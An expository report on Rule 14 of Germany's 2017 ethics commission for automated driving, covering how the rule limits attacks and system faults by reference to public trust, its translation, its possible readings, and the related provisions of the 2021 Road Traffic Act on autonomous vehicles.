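# The German ethics commission's rule on attacks and manipulation in automated driving

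## The commission and the wording of the rule

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts who advised the German transport minister on self-driving vehicles. In June 2017 it published a report with 20 ethical rules. Much of the public discussion was about unavoidable crashes and whether a computer may choose between victims. Rule 14 instead addresses hackers and faulty systems, and holds that automated driving is justifiable only to the extent that neither causes harm grave enough to permanently damage people's confidence in road transport.

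### Who sat on the commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then head of the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI), appointed the commission and asked it for ethical guidelines on automated and connected driving. It first met on 30 September 2016, according to *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016) from the press service Science Media Center. The official English version of the commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), records five plenary sessions in Berlin and an extra day on which members tried out experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. Dobrindt and the chair, Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, presented the report on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from acatech, the German academy of engineering.

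Lawyers formed the largest group. Besides Di Fabio, there were Dirk Heckmann, who taught security and internet law, the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, and Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor general. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann, Christoph Lütge and Armin Grunwald came from philosophy and ethics, and Manfred Broy and Henning Kagermann from software and engineering. The carmakers had two seats, held by Renata Jungo Brüngger of Daimler's management board and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen. August Markl, president of the motoring club ADAC, and Klaus Müller of the federation of consumer organisations represented road users and customers. The remaining member was Anton Losinger, auxiliary bishop of Augsburg.

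The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), the federal IT security authority, had no seat on the commission. In January 2017 the commission questioned nine outside experts, each of whom first gave a short talk. One of them, Markus Ullmann, a head of division at the BSI, spoke on cyber security. The published report gives his topic but not what he said, so readers cannot tell from it how far Rule 14 reflects the BSI's advice.

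The rule's origin within the commission is just as hard to trace, because the report does not attribute any rule to a particular working group. Five groups prepared the material. Hilgendorf's group covered unavoidable harm, Heckmann's covered data and data security, and Grunwald's covered the interaction of human and machine. Lutz-Bachmann's group looked at the ethical context beyond road traffic, including other connected technologies, and Kagermann's looked at responsibility for software and infrastructure. Rule 14 could have come from Heckmann's, Lutz-Bachmann's or Kagermann's group, or from the plenary.

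### Advice without legal force

The commission could not make law. ITAS's *Ethics committee on automated driving* (2016), a notice from the research institute that Grunwald headed, calls it an "advisory board". Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017), a law firm note, describes the rules as non-binding recommendations to industry, but says German courts might look to them in liability cases. Parliament also legislated without waiting for the commission's report. An amended Road Traffic Act with the first German provisions on automated driving took effect on 21 June 2017, the day after the report came out.

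The members discussed the contested question of whether the servers that receive a car's data should belong to the manufacturer or to a neutral body. They recommended neither, because they regarded the choice as a policy matter for parliament. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) later examined how to balance voluntary ethics codes against binding legislation, and treated the commission's work as such a code. Any legal force that the concerns of Rule 14 have today comes from statute, mainly the 2021 Act on autonomous driving.

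### Levels of automation

Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At Level 2 the human has full control and the car assists. At Level 3 the car drives itself for stretches, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the driver can hand over the whole task in defined circumstances, which the commission specified by type of road, speed range and environmental conditions. A Level 5 vehicle drives itself on every road, at every speed and in all conditions. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the levels reflect how much the driver is still involved more than how sophisticated the technology is.

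The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, neither of which was on the market in 2017. That focus matters for Rule 14 because a Level 2 driver who feels the steering behave oddly can still brake, while a Level 5 car may be carrying only a sleeping passenger or driving empty to a customer, with no one to notice the problem and step in.

The English translation is inconsistent in naming the levels of automation. The translators mostly rendered "vollautomatisiert" (Level 4) as "highly automated" and usually rendered "hochautomatisiert" (Level 3) as "conditionally automated". But in Rule 17, on abrupt handovers to the driver, they used "highly automated" for "hochautomatisiert", so an English reader may think the rule concerns Level 4 rather than Level 3. Rule 14 is unaffected because it mentions no level. On its face, it applies to automated driving in general, although the commission mainly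 had the upper two levels in mind.

### What Rule 14 requires

Under the rule, people may rely on automated driving only to the extent that neither attacks nor innate system weaknesses lead to harm that would, in the official English, "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". Attacks are deliberate interference from outside, and the commission singled out manipulation of the IT system. Innate system weaknesses are faults or fragilities that can cause harm without an attacker.

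The German original is an annex to Bundesregierung (2017), the printed paper the federal government used to send the report and its own action plan to parliament that August. The rule's meaning in the German differs from the BMVI translation in several places.

Rule 14 calls automated driving "nur in dem Maße vertretbar", justifiable only to the degree that the condition holds. The English "only to the extent" is accurate, but readers can easily miss that it describes a matter of degree. Rule 2 uses "nur vertretbar, wenn" (justifiable only if), which sets a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Under Rule 14, more automated driving is acceptable the better the possible harm is contained. A few shuttles on a fixed route might be acceptable with protection that would be far too weak for every car on the autobahn. The commission did not say this explicitly, but Rule 5 is consistent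 with it, since it lists confining vehicles to controllable traffic environments among the means of preventing critical situations. "Vertretbar" is also a fairly modest word for something one can defend, and elsewhere in the report the translators rendered it as "reasonable".

"Denkbare Angriffe" means "conceivable attacks". The phrase is broad, so a manufacturer cannot object that an attack is unlikely or that nobody has tried it yet. Taken alone, it would set an impossible standard, because someone can always imagine a worse attack. The rule is workable because the commission tied the limit to an attack's consequences and did not require that attacks never succeed. If a hacker immobilises one car in a side street, the attack has succeeded, but the rule is probably still satisfied. The standard remains severe for a large fleet that shares software and a data connection, because the worst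 conceivable attack on it would have very serious consequences.

The phrase about system weaknesses came out worse in translation. In the English sentence they stand between two commas together with manipulation of the IT system, as though a weakness were a kind of attack. The German has "oder auch immanente Systemschwächen", roughly "or, for that matter, inherent system weaknesses", and no comma closes the phrase off. Grammatically both readings are open in German, but only one makes sense, since a software fault is not an attack. On that reading the rule has two separate triggers, and a breakdown that nobody intended counts as fully as a hack. ("Inherent" would also have been the better adjective. The translators chose it themselves for "immanent" in the commentary, and wrote "innate" only in the rule.)

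The largest difference is in the verb. *Erschüttern Translations, meanings and synonyms*, a DeutschGo dictionary page, translates "erschüttern" as to shake or to shock. "Shatter" is stronger, so the English sets a higher threshold than the German. Confidence must all but collapse before the harm counts, whereas in the German it is enough for confidence to be seriously shaken. "Lastingly shake" would be closer to what the commission wrote than "lastingly shatter". Both versions also require the damage to last. "Nachhaltig" often means "sustainable" today, but here it has its older sense of long-term or lasting, the first group of meanings in Wiktionary's *nachhaltig* entry. A week of alarming headlines would not be enough if people then drove, cycled and crossed the street as before.

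The commission wrote of "das Vertrauen in den Straßenverkehr" (trust in road traffic), not trust in automated vehicles. This includes the trust of cyclists and drivers of older cars, who did not choose the technology but cannot avoid encountering it. If a hack drove customers away from robotaxis but everyone kept using the roads without worry, the limit in the text of Rule 14 would not have been reached, even though the operators would suffer badly. Surveys that ask people whether they would ride in a self-driving car therefore measure something related to, but different from, the trust the rule protects.

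The commission did not explain how to apply the limit. It named no authority to decide when public confidence has suffered, no way to measure that confidence and no period after which damage counts as lasting. A regulator would also need to judge the effect on public confidence in advance, when that is hard to do. In comments collected for Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017), Hermann Winner, an automotive engineer at the Technical University of Darmstadt, found hardly any concrete guidance for programmers in the rules and described many of them as rather abstract target states that other groups had already set out. His example was Rule 8, on dilemmas, but the criticism applies at least as well to Rule 14.

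The rule attracted little notice at the time. The Bird & Bird note summarises the report under eleven headings, from liability to data protection, and none of them covers attacks. The government's summary for parliament, in Bundesregierung, covers IT security and the manipulation of centrally controlled vehicles but omits the rule's limit based on public confidence.

### The rules around it

Rule 14 does not stand alone, and four other rules bear on how to read it.

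Rule 2 puts protecting people before every other consideration of usefulness. It makes licensing automated systems justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The human record is poor, with about 3,500 deaths a year in ordinary German traffic, according to comments by Grunwald that the Science Media Center gathered in 2016. Nothing in the text allows a good accident record under Rule 2 to make up for a failure under Rule 14.

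Rule 3 requires the state to license and monitor driving systems. It allows systems to be introduced despite risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the balance of risks is fundamentally positive. A remaining possibility of hacking therefore does not by itself rule out automated driving, but Rule 14 limits how much damage hacking may cause.

Rule 13 concerns a future in which a central system controls all motor vehicles, as in rail and air transport. The commission called this ethically questionable if, and to the extent that, such a system cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicle control. This is stricter than Rule 14, because the commission wanted manipulation of a central system ruled out but was prepared to accept attacks on automated driving in general if their effects stayed small.

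Rule 19 comes closest to an engineering requirement. In an emergency the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help, and the commission wanted a common definition of that condition. The terminology in its commentary was still unsettled. The German edition, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), has "safe vehicle condition" ("sicheren Fahrzeugzustand"), while the English has "minimal risk condition", which is more cautious because a car that has stopped on a motorway is not necessarily safe. The legislature adopted the more cautious term in 2021, and Kriebitz and colleagues trace the idea back to the commission's code. Winner thought that Rules 15 to 20, including this one, were a matter for other experts.

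## Why the commission made public trust the limit

The commission never explained why it made public trust the limit in Rule 14, rather than a maximum number of victims or a standard of technical protection. Part IV of its report, the commentary, refers by number to Rules 2, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15, but not to Rule 14. Four passages deal with attacks and breakdowns. Together they contain most of an argument for this limit, but the step from a dangerous dependence on technology to public trust is missing.

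### What the commission wrote about attacks

In section 1.2 the commission conceded that nobody can completely rule out malfunctions of connected systems or attacks from outside. The official English version of its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), describes such risks as rare but "inherent in complex systems". The German text uses the same adjective here as in Rule 14, so the rule's phrase "innate system weaknesses" probably comes from this passage. The commission judged that, in purely utilitarian terms (adding up only benefits and harms), the gains in mobility, safety and time outweigh these risks at first sight. It immediately added that ethics must also address how far people may surrender themselves to their own machines. So the commission wanted some limit besides the balance of benefits and harms.

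The same section compares self-driving cars with lifts. People feared breakdowns when electronic control replaced the lift attendant, but lifts are now among the safest means of transport in the world. The commission concluded that scepticism about self-driving cars is normal, but it warned against dismissing the sceptics as naive, because road transport is "part of the lifeblood of modern societies". This warning is the closest Part IV comes to explaining why the rule protects confidence in road transport rather than confidence in a product. Avoiding road transport is usually harder than taking the stairs instead of a lift.

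Section 8 is about dependence on technical systems. Food, information, health care and energy already rely on them, and the commission regarded some systemic risk as the unavoidable result. Systemic risk here means the risk that one failure or attack disables or endangers many vehicles, or the whole transport system, at once. Digital control would expose road traffic to more of this risk. The commission thought this defensible in utilitarian terms "as long as the risks are deemed to be low", and called on manufacturers and the state to do more for IT security.

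Where the English translation of section 8 has "worst-case scenario", the German original in Bundesregierung has "größten anzunehmenden 'Unfall'". This is the nuclear industry's term for the worst accident that engineers must assume when they design a plant, and that the plant must be able to keep under control. The commission put only the word for "accident" in quotation marks, presumably because a hack is no accident. Germans also use the abbreviation, GAU, loosely for any fiasco, so the choice of words may mean little. Taken literally, the term implies that designers should decide which worst case a system has to withstand and then design for it.

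Section 9 compares a car that relies only on its own sensors and memory with one that also uses data from central servers, roadside transmitters and other cars. These extra sources might warn it of a traffic jam beyond the brow of a hill, but they also give attackers more ways to get in. The commission asked how much risk of misuse is acceptable once cars are centrally controlled. It was thinking mainly of surveillance, and it wrote that more convenience and safety could not justify the loss of freedom.

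The most practical passage, in section 11.2, proposes a check before each journey. The car would test its own systems, its connection to the manufacturer's servers and whether all critical software updates are installed. In the German version, a car with a fault or a missing critical update should visibly not offer the automated function at all. The English version requires only an indication that the function is unavailable, which sounds more like a warning light. The proposal is sensible for a single car, but if a manufacturer discovers a critical flaw and the update is slow to arrive, every affected car in a fleet loses its automation at the same time. That protects people from the attack but causes a milder form of the outage discussed in section 8. The commission also suggested considering cars that can keep their drivers safe without any outside connection, which would help cars already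 on the road but not a fleet that isn't allowed to set off.

### Grunwald's argument about dependence

In the English edition, the Ethics Commission supported its point about systemic instability with a footnote to a 2015 chapter on the social risks of autonomous driving by one of its members, Armin Grunwald. Grunwald first asked who bears a risk and whether they can avoid it. A motorcyclist chooses the danger. Shoppers can avoid a food additive if the label mentions it, and people who live near a waste incinerator can move away only at great cost. People cannot avoid some risks at all, such as polluted groundwater. Grunwald argued that these situations need different justifications, and that averaging costs and benefits across society hides the differences.

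He then separated ordinary crashes from failures of the system. A crash involves one or a few vehicles, and society handles it through emergency services, liability law and insurance. Germans accept the yearly toll of such crashes without protest. A system failure could affect far more vehicles, because a handful of companies would probably supply software with the same basic structure to very many cars. One fault could then stop or misdirect them all, causing enough damage to affect the economy. Road users could do almost nothing to avoid that risk, so Grunwald wanted an open public debate about it.

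In Grunwald's view, the severity of a breakdown would depend on what people could still do by hand. Society would cope if passenger cars kept their steering wheels and enough people could drive them. Freight would be harder, because haulage firms with automated lorries would no longer employ enough drivers to operate them manually, and a long outage could interrupt supplies to shops and factories. The drivers who did take over would be out of practice, and they would all have to start on the same day. Grunwald thought defences against hackers were necessary and feasible, but he expected attackers to keep finding ways round them.

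He still called the overall risk to the public rather unproblematic and wrote that autonomous driving, unlike nuclear power, has no catastrophic scenario. Oddly, the commission cited him in the section where it borrowed the nuclear industry's term for a catastrophe. Either the commission was more worried about hacking than he was, or it used the term loosely.

Grunwald also wrote about trust, though not as a limit on the technology. He argued that people accept a technology only if they trust the institutions behind it. He blamed the early advocates of nuclear power for squandering public trust by treating critics as ignorant. Nanotechnology researchers openly admitted what they did not know, and he thought this had kept the debate constructive.

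One can reconstruct the commission's missing step from this material, although neither Grunwald nor the commission did so. People cannot avoid the roads or inspect the software in the cars around them, so they have to rely on assurances from manufacturers and authorities. A crash casts doubt on one car or driver, but a successful mass attack shows everybody at once that the assurances were worth little. A society that has given up other transport then has nothing to fall back on. On this reconstruction, it is reasonable to protect trust because road traffic cannot work without it and accident statistics do not measure its loss.

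Other members' public comments add little. Henning Kagermann spoke at a German Ethics Council conference the day after the commission presented its report (transcript in Deutscher Ethikrat, *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern*, 2017). He explained that a manufacturer can train one neural network and copy it into every car of a type, which he saw as an advantage because testers who have examined one copy know them all. He did not mention that an attacker who has defeated one copy has probably defeated them all too. He did warn that cyberattacks become more likely as systems become more connected and depend more on software, but he was talking about factories.

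Gelowicz (2018) compared a self-learning car with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began to spread abuse in 2016, and suggested that someone could manipulate the car in a similar way. The comparison appears in *Autos verklagen?*, a trade-press article about Eric Hilgendorf's work, but it is the reporter's, not Hilgendorf's. Christoph Lütge did not mention attacks in his interview for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, but he insisted that people must be able to switch off automated control. This would also be useful in an outage, as long as they still know how to drive.

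### The state's duty to protect IT systems

The commission ended section 8 by saying that the state has a "protective mandate" to ensure the integrity of these systems. In section 11.2 it added confidentiality and traced the duty to European and constitutional law. The federal government accepted this. In its action plan (Bundesregierung), it promised measures to secure the systems' integrity and committed to high safety requirements, including protection against manipulation of the vehicle's controls.

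The pairing of integrity and confidentiality closely resembles a fundamental right that the Federal Constitutional Court recognised in February 2008, the right to the guarantee of the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The case concerned a state intelligence service that wanted to search people's computers in secret, so the right primarily protected citizens against the state. The commission, however, wanted the state to protect citizens against hackers. German constitutional law has long derived duties to protect citizens from the rights to life and health. Extending these duties to IT systems is a natural further step, but the commission did not argue for it.

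The commission also did not cite the judgment, although it cited the court's 2006 decision on shooting down hijacked aircraft. Its chair, Di Fabio, did not help decide the 2008 case. He was a judge at the court from 1999 to 2011, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020), but he sat in the Second Senate, and the First Senate decided the case. The similar wording makes it likely that the judgment influenced the commission, but nothing in the report confirms this.

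The state's duty matters for Rule 14 because it makes the state, as well as the manufacturer, answerable for attacks. Under Rule 3 the state licenses and monitors the vehicles. If hackers take over thousands of licensed cars, people have reason to doubt the licence as well as the manufacturer, and this doubt could extend to every other vehicle the authority has approved.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how far Rule 14 can diverge from the positive balance of risks in Rule 2. The commission gave no such example.

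Suppose a country has 3,000 road deaths a year and automation halves them, saving 1,500 lives. Suppose also that a mass attack killing 5,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected toll of the attack is 50 deaths a year, so automation still saves 1,450 lives a year on average and passes Rule 2 by a wide margin. The chance of an attack would have to reach 30% a year before the gain disappeared.

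Over 30 years the chance of at least one such attack is about 26%. Even if one happens, automation has saved 45,000 lives in ordinary traffic, compared with 5,000 lost in the attack. But in the year of the attack 6,500 people die on the roads, more than twice as many as before automation, and most of them are killed deliberately. Rule 14 depends on how that year would affect everyone else's confidence in using the roads.

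The calculation can also include the loss of trust. Suppose that people refuse automated cars for ten years after the attack. The 1,500 lives that automation would have saved each year are then lost, 15,000 in all, which is three times the toll of the attack. If the probability of an attack is 1% a year, the attack and its aftermath together cause an expected 200 deaths a year, and automation still saves a net 1,300 lives. So if Rule 14 ever forbids something that Rule 2 allows, the reason must be a harm that the death toll leaves out, such as people becoming too afraid to travel to work or let their children cross the street.

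The 1% is the least reliable figure in the example. Engineers can estimate how often brakes fail because those failures are not deliberate. An attacker chooses when to act, and the probability of an attack can rise suddenly when someone finds a flaw that a million cars share. This is a good reason to consider the size of the worst case separately, as well as multiplying it by a guessed probability.

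### Three readings of the rule

The commission did not say what should follow if an attack of this kind is possible. Its text leaves room for three readings.

On the strictest reading of the rule, automated driving is unjustifiable as long as anyone can conceive of an attack that would destroy public trust. The word "conceivable" supports this reading, as does the lack of any mention of probability. But the commission accepted in section 1.2 that nobody can exclude attacks, and under Rule 6 introducing automated systems may be ethically required if it reduces harm. Reading the rule as a ban would also make most of the other rules pointless. In a reaction collected by Science Media Center, Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) remarked that no technology is 100% safe.

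A second interpretation is that the rule limits the scale and conditions of use. This fits the rule's wording, which makes the matter one of degree. If the fleet in the example were divided among ten systems with separate software, update channels and keys, a successful attack on one would kill 500 people instead of 5,000. With a 1% chance of a successful attack on each system per year, the expected toll would still be 50 deaths a year. Under Rule 2 the two arrangements are equally good. Under Rule 14 the divided fleet is probably better, because no single attack can reach everybody. However, attacks would succeed more often, in almost 10% of years, and a series of smaller disasters might also reduce trust. The systems must also be separate in practice, because ten brands that buy the same component from one supplier may effectively be a single system.

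On the third reading, Rule 14 imposes a duty to prevent the worst case. This draws on section 8, where the commission demanded more IT security from manufacturers and the state so that hacking would not bring the system down. Checking for missing updates is one way to carry out that duty. But this reading is too lenient, because a manufacturer could do everything reasonable and still be unable to contain an attack, and the rule makes automated driving depend on whether attacks are actually contained.

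The second reading fits the text best. On that reading, the duty of prevention is the means of staying within the limit. If protection is no longer adequate, automated driving has to be restricted, for instance to fewer vehicles, lower speeds or roads where a stopped car does little damage.

Although the commission wrote of rare events in section 1.2 and of low risks in section 8, the rule includes neither qualification. One could read them into it, but low probability makes more sense as a necessary condition for disregarding an attack than as a sufficient one, because in both sections the commission called its favourable judgment utilitarian, and in section 1.2 it said that ethics must ask further questions. The nuclear term suggests a workable compromise, in which an authority decides in advance which attacks a system must withstand and leaves out far-fetched ones.

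### Objections to trust as a limit

Public trust is an odd basis for a rule, and there are three serious objections to it that the commission didn't discuss. Some of the replies draw on the commission's text or on Grunwald, and the rest are this report's own.

People may lose trust over something small. Grunwald recalled the "moose test", in which a single widely reported incident on a test track damaged a car's reputation far beyond the harm done. If trust is the limit, a frightening video could count for more than a thousand deaths that get little attention, and an attacker who wants automated cars off the road would only need to scare people. The best reply is that the rule covers only lasting harm to trust in road transport as a whole. Grunwald expected scandals to hurt the brand involved rather than the technology, let alone road traffic in general. He also distinguished between the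 risks people actually accept and those they have good reason to accept. A regulator could use the second standard by asking whether a well-informed person would be right to lose confidence. That would make the rule fairer, but it goes beyond the wording, which doesn't require the loss of trust to be justified.

Trust can also survive real danger when nobody knows about it. Under Rule 14, the test is what conceivable attacks would lead to, so a secret flaw counts from the day it exists, whatever people currently believe. A manufacturer that keeps the public calm by hiding a serious flaw therefore complies only on a crude reading of the rule. Rule 12 also entitles the public to proper information about new technologies. However, the wording of Rule 14 cannot make anyone disclose the flaw, and a licensing authority cannot apply the test to a flaw it never learns of.

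Nobody can measure damage to public trust until it has happened, and by then the rule has failed. Rule 2 has a similar problem, because the Ethics Commission left open, in section 11.1, how much safer than a human a system must be for society to accept it. Kagermann admitted at the conference recorded by Deutscher Ethikrat that nobody could yet say what a "significant" gain in safety means. Still, accident figures eventually show whether automation has reduced harm, while there are no such figures for a catastrophe that has not happened. A regulator would therefore have to work with substitutes that engineers can examine beforehand: how many vehicles one attack can reach, how quickly the operator can stop them safely, how long recovery takes and whether people can still get about in the meantime. These measure exposure rather than trust, so a regulator who uses them has to make an assumption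 about how people behave, namely that an attack which stays small and ends quickly will not shake public confidence for long.

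## How the 2021 Road Traffic Act deals with attacks and manipulation

Parliament passed an Act on autonomous driving (the 2021 Act) nearly four years after the federal government promised protection against manipulation in its action plan. The Act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), several of which concern attacks and faults. These sections impose specific duties on makers and operators but do not make public trust a condition of automated driving.

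### Where the provisions came from

The government did not mention Rule 14 in the explanatory memorandum to the bill, printed with the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It cited the commission only for section 1e(2) no. 2, on unavoidable accidents. There it followed Rule 7, which puts human life before other legal interests.

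The government gave quite different reasons for some of the provisions that help against attacks. For instance, it required that someone always be able to switch off the autonomous driving function because it read the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic as demanding this. Kriebitz and colleagues trace the minimal-risk condition back to the commission, but the government does not make that connection in the memorandum. It may well have had the commission's warnings in mind, but the similarity is weak evidence of this, because anyone who puts a driverless vehicle on the road has to decide what it should do when its connection fails.

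### What the vehicle must do

The Act permits driverless operation at Level 4 in areas that an authority has approved. Every vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres from outside. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly and may be responsible for several vehicles, so much of the protection has to work without human attention.

Section 1e(2) no. 10 deals with attacks most directly. It requires the vehicle to have sufficiently stable radio links, above all to the supervisor, that are protected against unauthorised interference. If the link breaks or someone gains access without permission, the vehicle must put itself into the minimal-risk condition. The government explained "sufficient" as redundancy, so that when one link fails, another should still connect the vehicle to the supervisor.

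The original bill required only that links be "sufficiently secure". In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee instead required them to be stable and protected against interference. These are separate requirements, since a link that is well protected against intruders can still drop out in a tunnel. The committee also tightened the definition of the minimal-risk condition. The vehicle has to stop in the safest place possible, switch on its hazard lights, and protect both other people and its occupants, whom the bill's definition had left out. The Bundestag passed the bill with the committee's changes on 20 May 2021.

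Section 1e(2) no. 7 covers much of what Rule 14 calls innate system weaknesses. The vehicle must recognise its system limits and enter the minimal-risk condition when it reaches one or when a technical fault impairs autonomous driving. No. 6 also requires the vehicle to report any impairment to the supervisor at once. The government deliberately left "system limits" undefined because it expected vehicles to differ in ability.

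Two other provisions help against attacks, although the government did not present them that way. Under no. 5, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger anyone, which should also limit what an intruder posing as the supervisor can do. Under no. 8, as the committee amended it, passengers can deactivate the vehicle too, so they do not depend entirely on a radio link that somebody else may control.

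These provisions work only if the vehicle detects that something is wrong. If an intruder's access looks normal, nothing triggers a stop. An attack that doesn't involve the radio link falls under no. 7 at best, and only if the vehicle detects a fault or limit. Hessel (2021), a lawyer specialising in cyber security, was particularly worried about attacks that mislead a vehicle's perception of its surroundings. In his written evidence to the committee, *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, he pointed out that a method that deceives one vehicle can work on any number of others.

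### What the maker must prove

Section 1f(3) sets out the maker's duties. Under no. 1, the maker must prove that the vehicle's electronic and electrical architecture, and any outside architecture connected to it, are secure against attacks. The outside architecture presumably includes the control centre. The maker must give this proof to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal authority that approves vehicles, and to the authority responsible for the operating area. The duty lasts throughout development and operation, which is sensible because a vehicle that was secure when approved can become insecure when somebody finds a flaw.

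Taken literally, no. 1 is impossible to meet, since the commission itself accepted that nobody can rule out attacks. The government expected less of makers in its reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. According to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2021), it expected them to ensure security according to the state of the art, if necessary through software updates. Rule 14 is stricter because it depends on the harm rather than the maker's diligence.

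Under no. 2, the maker must carry out a risk assessment and show that it has protected critical parts of the vehicle against the dangers it found. A danger that the maker overlooks therefore falls outside this duty, though perhaps not outside no. 1. Under no. 3, the maker must prove that the radio link is sufficiently secure. The committee left the old wording of this provision unchanged. Under no. 6, a maker that recognises manipulation must inform the KBA and the authority responsible for the operating area immediately and take the necessary measures, which according to the memorandum may include a recall.

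Under no. 4, the maker must also make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. Hessel thought this gave self-certification too much weight. He argued that independent third parties should certify compliance because the requirements were so complex, and that European law was already moving in that direction. Section 1e(4) also requires the vehicle to meet the requirements, so in principle the Act does not rely on the declaration alone. But the government admitted in the memorandum that authorities could not yet check some of the requirements, and it was willing to accept the declaration instead for a transitional period. Hessel's objection is strongest for those requirements, although independent certifiers would have faced the same difficulty wherever no agreed test existed.

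### The KBA and the BSI

The KBA can end an approval it has granted. Under section 1e(5), an objection or court action by the maker does not suspend that decision, so the vehicles have to stay off the road during the dispute. The original bill applied this rule only to revocation, which in German administrative law ends an approval that was lawful when granted. The Bundesrat pointed out that the bill did not cover withdrawal, which ends an approval that was unlawful from the start.

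If a hidden security flaw meant that vehicles had never met the requirements, their approval would have been unlawful from the start. Because of this gap, the maker could then have kept the vehicles running during its appeal. The Bundestag committee closed the gap by adding withdrawal to the provision.

The BSI, the federal IT security authority, has a smaller role. The Bundesrat wanted manufacturers to submit the evidence of their risk assessments to the BSI as well as the KBA. The government rejected this in its reply, printed in a Bundestag paper. It said that the BSI was not responsible for market surveillance or for checking manufacturers' documents, and that the extra work did not fit the cost estimate, which gave the BSI about €300,000 a year. Instead, section 1i(3) requires the KBA to consult the BSI on IT security when it draws up, applies and develops technical requirements. This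 makes the KBA clearly responsible, but it has to be able to judge the evidence without a BSI review.

The transport ministry set out the details in an ordinance, the AFGBV, which took effect in July 2022. Section 1j of the Act authorises the ministry to regulate IT security, market surveillance and the involvement of other authorities. The ordinance also requires the maker to present a security concept for the vehicle's IT.

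### The UN and EU security rules

UN Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to run a cyber security management system, an organised process for finding and dealing with risks throughout the life of a vehicle type. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses this system before the manufacturer can obtain type approval. Afterwards the manufacturer must report at least once a year on its monitoring and on new attacks. EU law has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

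Hessel told the committee that the UN rules went further than the bill because they required a management system and regulated remote software updates. He was right about the process, but the 2021 Act is stricter on reporting, since the manufacturer must disclose manipulation immediately. The outside assessment under the UN regulation also partly answers his objection to self-certification.

It was less clear in 2021 whether these rules covered driverless shuttles. In the Bundestag paper, the government argued that EU type approval presupposed a driver, and that a shuttle without a driver's seat might legally be closer to a robot than to a motor vehicle. The government therefore treated national approval as a temporary solution. In August 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 created a European type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. As first adopted, the procedure covered only vehicles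 built in small series, which also limited how many of them a single flaw could affect. Member states still decide where the vehicles may operate.

### Unauthorised access to a shuttle's radio link

Suppose someone gains unauthorised access to the radio link of a driverless passenger shuttle. Under section 1e(2) no. 10, the vehicle must stop in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights, without waiting for instructions. If the intruder commands a dangerous manoeuvre in the meantime, the vehicle must not carry it out.

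The technical supervisor must deactivate the autonomous driving function as soon as the vehicle indicates that this is necessary. Once the shuttle is in the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and make the scene safe. According to the memorandum, this includes telling the passengers what to do, keeping the shuttle from obstructing traffic and, if necessary, making an emergency call. These steps depend on the second, uncompromised link that the government meant by redundancy. If the intruder also controls that link, the passengers can still deactivate the vehicle, but the supervisor may not be able to reach them.

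The maker must notify the authorities once it recognises the manipulation, and must then remedy the problem, probably in every vehicle of the same design. But the evidence may be held by the keeper, usually the company that runs the shuttle. Section 1g requires the keeper to store the commands and information that the vehicle received from outside. The government wanted these records partly so that the authorities could assess possible unlawful interference. The keeper must store them only on certain occasions, such as an accident, an intervention by the supervisor or a disruption of operations, so it may not have to keep any record of an intrusion that causes none of these.

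Hessel argued that the maker would need much of this data for its security management and should be responsible for it. The committee left the responsibility with the keeper and required the maker only to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store the data. Any sensible keeper or supervisor would tell the maker about an intrusion, but Section 1f does not expressly require them to.

The KBA may demand the stored data if it needs them to monitor safe operation, and it can revoke or withdraw the approval. Sections 1e and 1f set no deadline for this decision and require no particular response to a single attack, so the KBA can act proportionately, for example by leaving the approval in place if the maker quickly fixes a minor flaw.

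The duties are harder to fulfil when an attack affects many shuttles at once. A supervisor responsible for 20 shuttles might need three minutes to speak to the passengers in each (both figures are invented). If all 20 stop together, the last group waits 57 minutes for a call that the Act requires immediately. The Bundesrat raised a similar problem, using pile-ups and storms as examples. It wanted the law to ensure that supervisors could handle numerous emergencies at once and to clarify what should happen if supervision itself failed. The government declined to change the bill and said that the ordinance would deal with these subjects.

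The passengers may also find it hard to get compensation. Normally the keeper is liable for injuries even without fault, and its insurer pays. According to the Bundestag record of the exchange, the government considered anyone who uses a driverless vehicle without the keeper's consent liable under section 7(3) StVG. The Bundesrat feared that hackers would often be impossible to find or unable to pay. It therefore wanted compulsory insurance to cover them, and a compensation fund to pay for deliberate harm.

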